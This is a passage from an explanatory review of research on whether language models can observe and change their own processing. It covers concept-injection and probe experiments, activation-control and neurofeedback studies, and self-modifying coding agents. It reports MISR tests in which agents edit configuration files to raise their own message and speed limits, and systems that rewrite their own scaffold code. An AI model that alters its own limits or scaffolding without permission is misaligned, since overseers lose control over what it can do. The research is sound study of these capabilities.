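These experiments show that ordinary, capable adults are often wrong about the causes of their choices, so human intelligence doesn't require a high level of read access to those causes. The experiments didn't compare people of different intelligence, so they don't show whether more intelligent people have more of this access.

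### Redirecting thought without rewriting its machinery

Even accurate self-monitoring doesn't guarantee control. Son and Hausman describe high-school students who said they needed to study the biology definitions they didn't know, but then hardly studied any. In another study, college students knew they would learn more by spreading their work over several weeks and planned to do so, but crammed just before the exam. Son and Hausman suggest that some of these apparent failures serve a different goal, such as avoiding discomfort.

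People who act on what they notice about their own thinking can change their strategy, but not the brain mechanisms beneath it. Since nobody can change those mechanisms, human studies can't compare people who differ in that ability to see how it relates to intelligence. The correlations psychologists find between intelligence and self-monitoring may also have a shared cause. Schooling, for example, can improve both reasoning and the habit of checking one's work, which would make them correlate even if neither depended on the other. An engineer can separate such abilities much more easily in a machine, by giving two copies of the same program different access to their own workings.

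## Whether language models can observe their own processing

Researchers can do experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, that nobody could do on people. They can record the internal activity behind an answer, change it, and ask the question again. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation before it predicts what comes next. The numbers each layer produces are called activations, and they differ for every text, unlike the model's weights. A model with read access to its own processing could obtain information about its activations.

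Language models often talk as though they can observe their own processing. They learned to write from text by people, who frequently describe their thoughts, so a model could produce a plausible account of its own thinking without observing any of it.

### Why a correct self-description is not enough

An agent introspects when it accurately reports or uses facts about itself, and when the processes those facts describe cause it to do so. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic (2025), illustrates why accuracy isn't enough. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, by repeating what it learned in training without examining its own structure.

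Lindsey adds two requirements. First, the internal state must influence the report from within the model, not through text the model has already written. If researchers make a model obsessed with one topic, it may notice the obsession after writing a few sentences, but anyone reading those sentences could notice it too. Second, the model must represent the fact that it is in that state, not merely express the state. If researchers stimulate the word "love" while asking a model what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, then finish with the stimulated word without having recognized anything beforehand. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the second requirement.

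Other researchers compare the model with an outsider. Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, requires an introspective model to have "privileged access", meaning that it explains itself more accurately than another model could with the same resources and the same view of its inputs and outputs. Li imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux because the user suggested it. An introspective model would report the user's influence. But another model that had seen the medical model give in to many users could report the same thing, so a correct report alone would not show whether the medical model had privileged access.

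Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, including judging whether a film review is favorable, which nobody calls introspection. They compare introspection to the reflection Smith built into 3-Lisp, in which a program uses a description of its own state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold might always be right, but it would not be monitoring itself in this sense.

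The threshold program has read access, but only to one number. A model could also have read access without the self-monitoring that Singh and colleagues want, and experiments can establish read access, the weaker ability, much more easily.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

In an early direct test for privileged access, Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behavior and another to predict the first model's behavior from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Singh and colleagues point out that it could have made them by simulating its own response, much as you can predict your answer to a question by answering it. Alex Byrne gives a similar account of how people know their own beliefs.

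In 2025 Siyuan Song and colleagues looked for the same advantage in models' judgments about language and did not find it. A model's reports matched its own linguistic knowledge better than a very different model's reports did, but this was largely because similar models give similar answers. The researchers tested fairly small models.

In a different design, researchers asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. In a 2025 study by Li Ji-An and colleagues, a model read labeled sentences about people's actions, some of them unethical, and then predicted the labels of new sentences with considerable success. Singh and colleagues repeated the test with labels based on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always giving the most common label. For another version of the task,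 they also trained simple classifiers on only the words of each sentence, without any of the model's processing, and these did at least as well as the models. The models had probably learned about the sentences rather than about themselves.

### Injecting a thought

Lindsey avoided this problem by adding to a model's activations a concept that was not in the text. To find the activation pattern for bread, for example, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the concept.

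In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought. Lindsey added the bread vector at a chosen layer on injection trials, while the model processed the question and wrote its reply, and added nothing on control trials. The question was the same on every trial, so the model could not use it to tell which kind of trial it was in.

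To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the publicly released models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect anything.

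When the injected concept was poetry, Claude described "a gentle intrusion or a whisper" and guessed that the thought was about language, or perhaps poetry. Researchers can check that a concept was injected and that it concerned poetry, but they can't check whether it resembled a whisper. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

To check whether injections simply make a model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim to detect a thought only because this lets it mention a word that the injection has made it more likely to say. When Lindsey gave it another way to mention the word, by inviting it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections. But without the explanation at the start,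 when asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 gave replies suggestive of introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

Smaller models may fail the test for yes-bias. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026), by Ely Hahami, Ishaan Sinha and Lavik Jain, compares answers about injected thoughts with answers to questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The injection made Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, lean toward yes just as much on both kinds of question, across 40 combinations of layer and injection strength.

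Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models use information about their earlier states when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey injected a vector representing the word into the activations from before it appeared, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had no similar effect. Claude therefore used information about its earlier state to decide whether it had intended the word.

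This effect was strongest with injections at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, and injections at that later layer did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that models have several introspective mechanisms. If so, models with the same score for read access could differ greatly in which kinds of self-report they are good at.

### How detection works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by Uzay Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, traces how Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, detects an injection. The model answers no by default. Components in its later layers, which Macar and colleagues call gates, promote this answer when nothing unusual is happening. An injection activates many components in the layers just after it, each sensitive to a particular kind of disturbance. Together, these components suppress the gates,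 letting the model answer yes.

Macar and colleagues tested this account by resetting the gates to their normal levels during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also measured how often the model named the concept when they began its reply with a claim that it had detected something. Resetting the gates reduced that rate only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so naming the concept relies largely on other components.

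The ability to tell injections from controls comes from training that follows learning to predict text. Before Gemma was trained as an assistant, it claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials, whether or not one had been injected. In OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training on good replies alone did not produce it. None of this training was about injected thoughts, and preferences from any one subject area were enough to produce at least some of the effect.

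These results make it unlikely that detection is just a bias toward answering yes. They also show a process that fits the threshold program quite well, in which many sensors respond to a disturbance and the answer changes when their combined effect is large enough.

### Noticing that something is wrong

If detection and naming use different components, a model may detect an injected concept without being able to name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the concept correctly in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Neither model reported a thought in the control trials.

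When Qwen named a wrong concept, it answered "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept and tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. A model with partial access to the content should make related mistakes, such as guessing "cake" for "bread".

A model that correctly names an injected concept may not have observed it either. The injection itself makes the model more likely to mention the concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that the model mentioned it much less often if they stopped the injection before the reply began. The process resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people explaining their own behavior with plausible guesses.

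Lederman and Mahowald also asked Qwen whether a different model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as when asked about itself, which suggests that the injection was biasing its answers to such questions. At the layers where it said yes more often about itself, it still gave some absurd answers. In one setting, it reported a feeling of having hands 29% of the time and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some of its detection at those layers is real, because it reported its own injections more often than any of these.

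Singh and colleagues doubt that even this detection concerns the model's own states. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, but they often classified these prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

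This shows that the models can't tell where a disturbance came from, but it doesn't show that they observe nothing about themselves. People can notice that they aren't thinking clearly without knowing whether the cause is tiredness or medicine. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could really monitor itself and still fail to identify the source. On injection trials the text contains nothing strange, so the models must be responding to something in their activations. Their read access is crude. They can detect that their processing is unusual, but they often misinterpret what they detect.

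How hard a test is depends partly on how obvious the disturbance is. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo nine short sentences, injected a vector into the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple external classifier, to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

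| Stage of OLMo's training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens of text | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| End of training on text, before training as an assistant | 99.1% | 89.6% |

At the earlier stage, an outsider could extract the information almost perfectly from the model's activations, but the model could not use it to answer. The designer clearly had access that the system lacked. The later success is less impressive than it looks because the answer was so easy to find. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even before training, when the weights were random. Rubin and colleagues therefore caution that a model able to locate an injection may have no general ability to inspect its own computation. A failure can also be misleading, since the fully trained version's score fell to 37.7% when they made the injection six layers later.

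### How much training can add

Small changes to a model can greatly improve detection. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or feelings, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this suppressed correct reports. When they removed the activation pattern that underlies Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms also rose from 0% to 7.3%. They then trained a single vector to add to the activations at one layer. On concepts not used in training, adding it raised detection by about 75 percentage points without causing any false alarms.

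Even a better prompt can improve detection. Macar and colleagues describe a study by Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which a prompt with accurate information about how models introspect raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. Joshua Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned models for the task. Their best results were 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, with no false alarms.

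Macar and colleagues think that the added vector mainly makes Gemma more willing to report what it already detects. If they are right, the vector hardly changed Gemma's ability to observe its own processing. These gains would then be weak evidence that this ability is a separate dimension from intelligence, even though one added vector is unlikely to have made Gemma much more intelligent.

Singh and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their tests because training may give a model a special mechanism for one task without revealing any general ability. A model that learns to recognize injected vectors from thousands of examples is learning much as it would learn to recognize spam. The third view predicts this, but it leaves open whether the model would be any better at noticing, for example, errors in its own reasoning. Rubin and colleagues also cite Zilu Tang and colleagues, who found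 that models can report an internal signal accurately by relying on another signal that happens to accompany it. The models relied less on this shortcut after training in which the researchers altered the internal signal directly.

### What newer models can report

Experiments on later Claude models examine ordinary thoughts as well as injected ones. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activation patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report and use in reasoning. Researchers found them by calculating, for every word in the vocabulary, which pattern makes the model more likely to say that word later. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains that they averaged this effect over a thousand texts to find what the model is generally ready to talk about, not just what it is about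 to say.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. The internal pattern for soccer was active before Claude answered "soccer". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for rugby, Claude reported thinking of rugby. This meets Lindsey's second requirement, that the report depend on the internal state. Claude could also name a concept, such as lightning, when researchers injected the pattern for it.

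These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Claude is much less able to report the rest. In one example from Anthropic, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French. Claude then named the language as French, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The processing that kept it writing in Spanish did not depend on the pattern it used to name the language.

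The researchers also deleted the most active of these patterns throughout a text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on problems requiring several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero. This is some of the best evidence for the first view, because the part of its processing that Claude can report is also the part it needs for difficult thinking.

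However, deleting a thought is different from removing access to it. If you forget which animal you were thinking of, you can't name it or work out how many legs it has, but this doesn't show that counting legs requires introspection. The sport experiment is also similar to Lindsey's example of "love". Researchers selected these patterns because they lead to words, so a model that says "rugby" after receiving the rugby pattern may be expressing the thought without observing it. Claude also reported only which sport it had in mind, not how it had chosen it.

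### When choices and self-reports part

A better test of whether self-knowledge is separable would hold a model's skill roughly constant while its self-reports change. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came close to doing this. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had a secret set of five weights between −100 and 100, one for each feature of the product. With features $x_i$ scaled to run from 0 to 1 and weights $p_i$, the better option is the one with the higher value of

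$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i.$$

For example, suppose that Samsa's weight is −100 for noise and −50 for price, and that two machines are otherwise the same. One scores 0.2 for noise and 0.9 for price, so its value is $-20 - 45 = -65$. The other scores 0.6 and 0.3, for a value of $-60 - 15 = -75$. Samsa should buy the quieter machine, even though it costs more.

The training data contained only pairs of options and the correct choices, not the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense was no help in guessing them. After training, Atkinson and colleagues used a series of a model's choices to estimate the weights it was actually using. In separate conversations that did not include those choices, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. They never trained it to answer this question.

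They then calculated two correlations. The first, between the weights implied by the model's choices and the character's true weights, measures how well the model decides. The second, between these implied weights and the weights the model reports, measures how well it describes its own decisions, whether or not they are good.

| Stage of training (Qwen3-32B) | Quality of decisions | Accuracy of self-reports |
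|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At the earlier stage, the model made good decisions but could report very little about how it made them. By the later stage, its self-reports had improved enormously and its decisions only a little. A model can therefore be good at a task with little knowledge of how it performs it. The comparison is imperfect because the decisions did improve somewhat, and it covers only one narrow skill. It doesn't show that two models of equal general intelligence can differ in self-knowledge.

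To find out what had changed inside the model, Atkinson and colleagues removed the newly trained weights a few layers at a time and observed when its choices and reports got worse. In the later version, the information about preferences appeared five or six layers earlier. They suggest that the model already had mechanisms for putting information into words, but that these mechanisms could use the information about preferences only if it was available early enough.

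Atkinson and colleagues also tested whether the reports and choices had a common source. They trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the earlier checkpoint and the other from the later one. Both decided well, but only the models from the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the newly added weights contributed to its choices and to its reports, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. This suggests the accurate reports tended to come from the same information as the choices, as introspection requires. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the method can't show whether a particular model is introspecting. A low-scoring model with accurate reports might have been right for some unrelated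 reason.

### Whether self-knowledge depends on scale

Atkinson and colleagues ran the same training on five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. After training, all five made decisions about equally well, with correlations of around 0.9. Before training, all but the smallest could describe their choices better than chance, probably because they both chose and reported according to common sense. Training on random preferences destroyed this agreement, and only the largest model began to recover it. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices.

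Models equally skilled at deciding differed in self-knowledge, which favors the second view. But self-knowledge returned only in the largest model, and larger models are generally more capable, so it may still depend on general intelligence, as the first view holds. Both views could be true if accurate self-report requires a certain level of general ability but that ability doesn't guarantee it. The 32-billion-parameter model at the earlier checkpoint fits this explanation, because it was already large enough but still reported poorly.

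Results for newer models also suggest that scale matters. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes of Gemma 4, and only the larger, with 31 billion weights, combined good decisions with accurate reports. Some training runs of the larger model still produced good decisions and poor reports, so size was not sufficient here either. Qwen's self-reports improved long after its decisions did, whereas Gemma's either improved along with its decisions or stayed poor.

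Two other results suggest that scale is not the whole explanation. The Qwen model with 14 billion weights could not report accurately when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences early. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement was not simply due to training fewer weights. When they let the model with 32 billion weights write out its reasoning before answering, its reports remained fairly accurate at the stages where its immediate answers were poor. It may have worked out what it would choose and drawn conclusions from that, which would be self-knowledge by inference rather than introspection.

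A model's ability to detect injected concepts has no simple relationship with its general capability. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's study, but among the other Claude models, the more capable ones were not consistently better. Singh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B, released in 2024, detected injections more often than the Claude models in Lindsey's study, while Qwen2.5-72B almost never did. The two studies used different settings, so the comparison with Claude is rough. But Llama and Qwen are about the same size, which suggests that detection does not depend mainly on scale. Larger models may have an advantage because they are more likely to store what they learn where their mechanisms for reporting can access it. If so, designers could give smaller models the same access by changing where those models store what they learn, as the experiment with the 14-billion-parameter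 model did.

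## Whether AI systems can change their own processing

A model that can observe something about its own processing may still be unable to change it. AI systems could change themselves at several levels. A language model might alter its activations while it processes a text, and an agent built on a model might rewrite its scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around the model. The deepest change would be to the weights. Researchers who test whether systems can change themselves usually keep the weights fixed, so it is less obvious what a system is changing when it changes "itself".

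### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested the shallowest kind of control a model could have over its own processing. Lindsey asked Claude to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and on other trials told it not to think about that word. Lindsey measured how closely Claude's activations during the sentence matched the vector for aquariums. Both prompts contain the word, so reading it can't alone explain a difference between the two conditions.

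In some layers, Claude represented the word "aquariums" more strongly when Lindsey told it to think about aquariums than when told not to. Even when told not to, Claude represented the word slightly more strongly than words nobody had mentioned. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no influence on what the model wrote.

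Models that process images can also change their activations when instructed to. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model described a photograph in a fixed sentence after being told either to imagine another object or not to think about it. Across the later layers, the activations matched that object better after "imagine" than after "do not think about" for 95–99% of the objects tested. For objects that neither prompt mentioned, the figure was 35–59%, roughly chance level. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that instructions to think or not think about a concept changed the activations of nine models.

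The two most capable Claude models did best at detecting injected thoughts, but Lindsey's basic result held in every model tested. Because every model passed that basic test, it can't show whether more capable models have finer control. The test is also easy, because the prompt names the thought. Mentioning aquariums may only prepare the model to talk about them, as a question about aquariums would.

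In Koch's terms, a model that thinks about aquariums changes its state, $x$, but not its organization, $\mathcal{O}$, so the same rules will process the next sentence. This is more like a person picturing a fish tank than a person learning a new way to concentrate.

### Learning to move a hidden score

Neurofeedback is a harder test because nobody tells the subject what to change. In a typical experiment with people, a circle on a screen grows when a scanner detects a certain pattern of brain activity, and participants learn by trial and error to make the circle grow.

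Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to seven Llama and Qwen models. They gave a model sentences about good and bad behavior, averaged its activations over each sentence to get a vector $\bar{h}$, and calculated how far this vector pointed in a chosen direction, $w$:

$$a = w^{\top}\bar{h}.$$

A sentence got the label 1 if $a$ was above the median and 0 if it was below. The model saw up to 256 labeled sentences, and the researchers then asked it to imitate one of the labels. In one version of the task, it wrote a new sentence. In the other, the researchers put a randomly chosen sentence in its reply and recorded its activations as it processed the words. They measured control by comparing the average of $a$ when the model was imitating label 1 with the average when it was imitating label 0:

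$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation. If $d$ is 1, the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

Models could move their activations the right way in both versions, but the effect was much smaller when they couldn't choose the sentence. It was generally larger in bigger models and in later layers. Models had the most control over the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and they did better with directions along which their activations naturally vary a lot. When they tried to move their activations along directions with less natural variation, the activations shifted more along other directions, on average, than along the intended one. Ji-An and colleagues estimate that a model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions of its activations, out of thousands.

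A model could succeed in this task without any access to its activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that if the sentences labeled 1 are mostly about helping people, the model can simply write another sentence about helping people, and the content of that sentence will move its activations in the right direction. Having researchers supply the sentence doesn't fully solve the problem, since the model may have been planning a kind sentence before the researchers substituted theirs.

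Aoki and colleagues asked models to repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and maximize a score shown after each repetition, without telling them that the score came from their activations. In some sessions, for example, the score rewarded activations typical of positive sentences, while in others it rewarded the opposite or was random. Of 120 comparisons, half concerned activations and half concerned how the models classified the sentence. The difference was statistically significant and in the right direction in 45, but the effects were always small. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 comparisons and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6, so control did not increase with size.

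### Changing the sentence or changing oneself

The objection from Aoki and colleagues can be tested directly by having a different model write the sentences. If a model moves its own score by observing its activations, it should do better than another model that sees only the score. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tried every pairing of five models, with one writing sentences and the other supplying the activations. They used 42 scores designed to be hard to guess from the text.

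After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. The other three models barely moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and neither moved its own significantly more than its skill with other models predicted. Both were good at finding sentences that raised a score, whichever model's activations the score came from. This fits the third view very well.

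Baldelli and colleagues then held the sentence constant, so a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. They compared sessions where they asked for a higher score with sessions where they asked for a lower one. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points. The gap for Qwen3.6-27B was 1.1 points, and Gemma-4-31B had a gap of only 0.4. The other seven models showed no control. In extra sessions, the researchers replaced the real scores with random numbers so they could subtract changes that would have happened anyway.

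These three models therefore have some write access to their activations, though it is very weak. Size alone doesn't explain which models have it, because Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B are larger than all three and showed none. The smaller models from the same recent families, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, also showed none, so general ability may matter. But general ability and write access shouldn't be equated, because Gemma-4-31B was by far the best at choosing sentences yet had the least control of the three when it couldn't choose them.

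Ji-An and colleagues mention a difference in training that may partly explain the weak results. People and animals have learned to control single neurons, but their training usually lasts hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the brain. The models had only the scores in the conversation to learn from, and their weights never changed.

### Noticing that a limit can be changed

An agent's scaffold is much easier to change than its activations, because it consists of ordinary files. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested whether agents would notice that they could edit these files when doing so would help. In one task, an agent had to solve a series of problems that required more messages than it was allowed to send. A configuration file set the limit, which the agent could raise with a simple command. In another, the agent worked too slowly to finish in time unless it found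 and changed a setting that controlled its speed.

An agent might fail because it can't solve the problems or edit a file, and that failure wouldn't show whether it understands its own situation. Fronsdal and Lindner therefore included a version without the limit and a version with explicit instructions for changing it. The best models of the time, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, usually solved the problems when there was no limit and succeeded about half the time with explicit instructions. Their performance fell sharply with fewer hints, and no model passed the hardest tasks even once in ten attempts. Some of those tasks also required the agent to read a set of rules first, because an edit that broke those rules would shut it down.

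Fronsdal and Lindner conclude that the models mainly lacked the ability to reason about themselves. This is plausible for the tasks with few hints, but the models succeeded about half the time when given explicit instructions, so they often failed at the practical part too. A carefully written prompt also raised performance by 5–20%, depending on the task, so part of the difficulty was getting the models to use abilities they already had.

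Those models are long out of date. Agents in more recent experiments rewrite far more of their scaffolds, but the researchers tell them to. These results therefore show how well an agent can improve itself when asked, which is a different ability from noticing that it could.

A message limit is part of the scaffold, not the language model, so an agent that raises it modifies itself only if the scaffold counts as part of the agent. Fronsdal and Lindner deliberately define the self broadly, to include an agent's code, settings, weights and tools.

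### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proof with a test. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The system starts with an archive of one coding agent, made up of a language model and a simple scaffold. At each step, it picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that have scored well. A fixed procedure written by people uses the parent's code and past results to produce an instruction about what to improve. The parent then follows this instruction to change its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive, where it can become a parent.

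The language model stays the same, and only the scaffold evolves. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Coding skill could explain this result by itself. The agent is tested on programming tasks, and rewriting its scaffold is also programming, so an agent that gets better at one will probably get better at the other. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would not hold for most other skills; learning to write better poetry, for example, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

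### Rewriting the procedure that proposes changes

Zhang and colleagues wanted a system that could also improve at other kinds of task. They combined the code that performs the task and the code that proposes changes into one program, which they call a hyperagent. The agent can edit all of this program. A hyperagent that planned routes could rewrite both its search procedure and its method for finding better ones.

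Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang and colleagues then gave them two tasks that require other skills. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that it learns a particular behavior. Hyperagents practiced by writing reward functions for walking, and the final test was to write one that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives the median score from five runs of 100 rounds each.

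| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed procedure for proposing changes | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |

The improvement in paper review is smaller than it looks. Random guessing would predict half the decisions correctly. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format.

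The system did much worse when it could rewrite the code that performed the tasks but had to keep its original procedure for proposing changes. It used the same language model, so the model's coding skill cannot account for the difference. The way the system organized its search for improvements also mattered. Hyperagents built a tool that tracked scores across versions and a memory in which they recorded why earlier changes had failed. In one note, they suggested combining the strengths of two earlier versions, and in a later one, they observed that the newest version accepted far too many papers.

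However, the agents did not have to make these improvements themselves. When people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure to each task, its scores were not significantly different from those of hyperagents, though hyperagents had the advantage that nobody had to adapt them. Five runs are too few to show that the two methods are equally good, but there is no clear sign that a procedure works better because the agent wrote it.

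### Whether the improved procedure works elsewhere

If hyperagents had learned only about papers and robots, their new procedures would be useless for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by moving them to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They froze each procedure, let it produce up to 50 new agents, and measured the improvement from the starting agent, $A$, to the best new one, $A^*$:

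$$\text{improvement at 50} = \text{score}(A^*) - \text{score}(A).$$

| What they moved to the new task | Median improvement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 |
| Only the code that performs the task | 0.100 |
| Only the procedure for proposing changes | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The procedure accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Procedures from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no improvement. The starting agents again scored 0 or close to it, and the original one failed because of the answer format, so part of the measured improvement came from fixing a basic fault. The benefit may also be mostly a head start. In a longer test of 200 rounds, hyperagents starting from scratch reached 0.610 and those with earlier experience reached 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant.

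Zhang and colleagues found that a procedure that had developed alongside one task agent improved an unfamiliar one just as well (last two rows of the table). If self-improvement required a special ability, we would expect the procedure to work better on the code it had developed alongside. The result therefore fits the third view, on which self-improvement is an ordinary skill. The test is imperfect because the procedure was frozen, so it was not rewriting itself at the time.

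Even hyperagents cannot change every part of their system. In the main experiments, people chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for selecting parent agents, and the language model stayed fixed. In Koch's scheme, hyperagents belong to the structural regime, because they change how they modify themselves but not the criterion for judging the results.

### Improving without a score

The Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents both learn from test results. A system could improve this way with little understanding, by making many changes and keeping the successful ones. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed the test results to see whether a coding agent could improve just by examining its code.

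In the ELITE method, the agent looks for weaknesses in its scaffold, proposes seven improvements, and makes each one in a separate copy of itself. It then compares the copies, decides which changes would work well together, and builds a new version that includes them. Automatic checks reject versions that can't run properly but don't measure how well a version performs. In one case, the agent combined a change that let it read a command's complete output with another that told it whether the command had succeeded.

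Ren and colleagues ran this process for ten rounds with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They compared it with the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system that judges agents by how well their descendants perform. Both used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, to guide their changes, while ELITE used no such scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agents solved.

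| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE without the automatic checks | 59.4 | 51.3 | 45.3 |

ELITE nearly matched the other systems on the tasks they had practiced on and did better on the other two benchmarks. This is good evidence of reflexive change, because the agent had no scores and had to choose its changes by reading its own code. But it could not reliably tell which changes would help. In one run, one of the seven copies from the first successful round solved only 3.3% of the tasks, and two later versions did worse than the ones they replaced. Without the automatic checks, the agent ended up no better than it had started on SWE-bench Pro and considerably worse on the other benchmarks.

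The agent may also have relied on knowledge already in its language model about how to design coding agents. It would then have been doing ordinary software engineering on its own program. Ren and colleagues did not compare how well it improved its own scaffold with how well it could improve another agent's.

### What changes when the weights stay fixed

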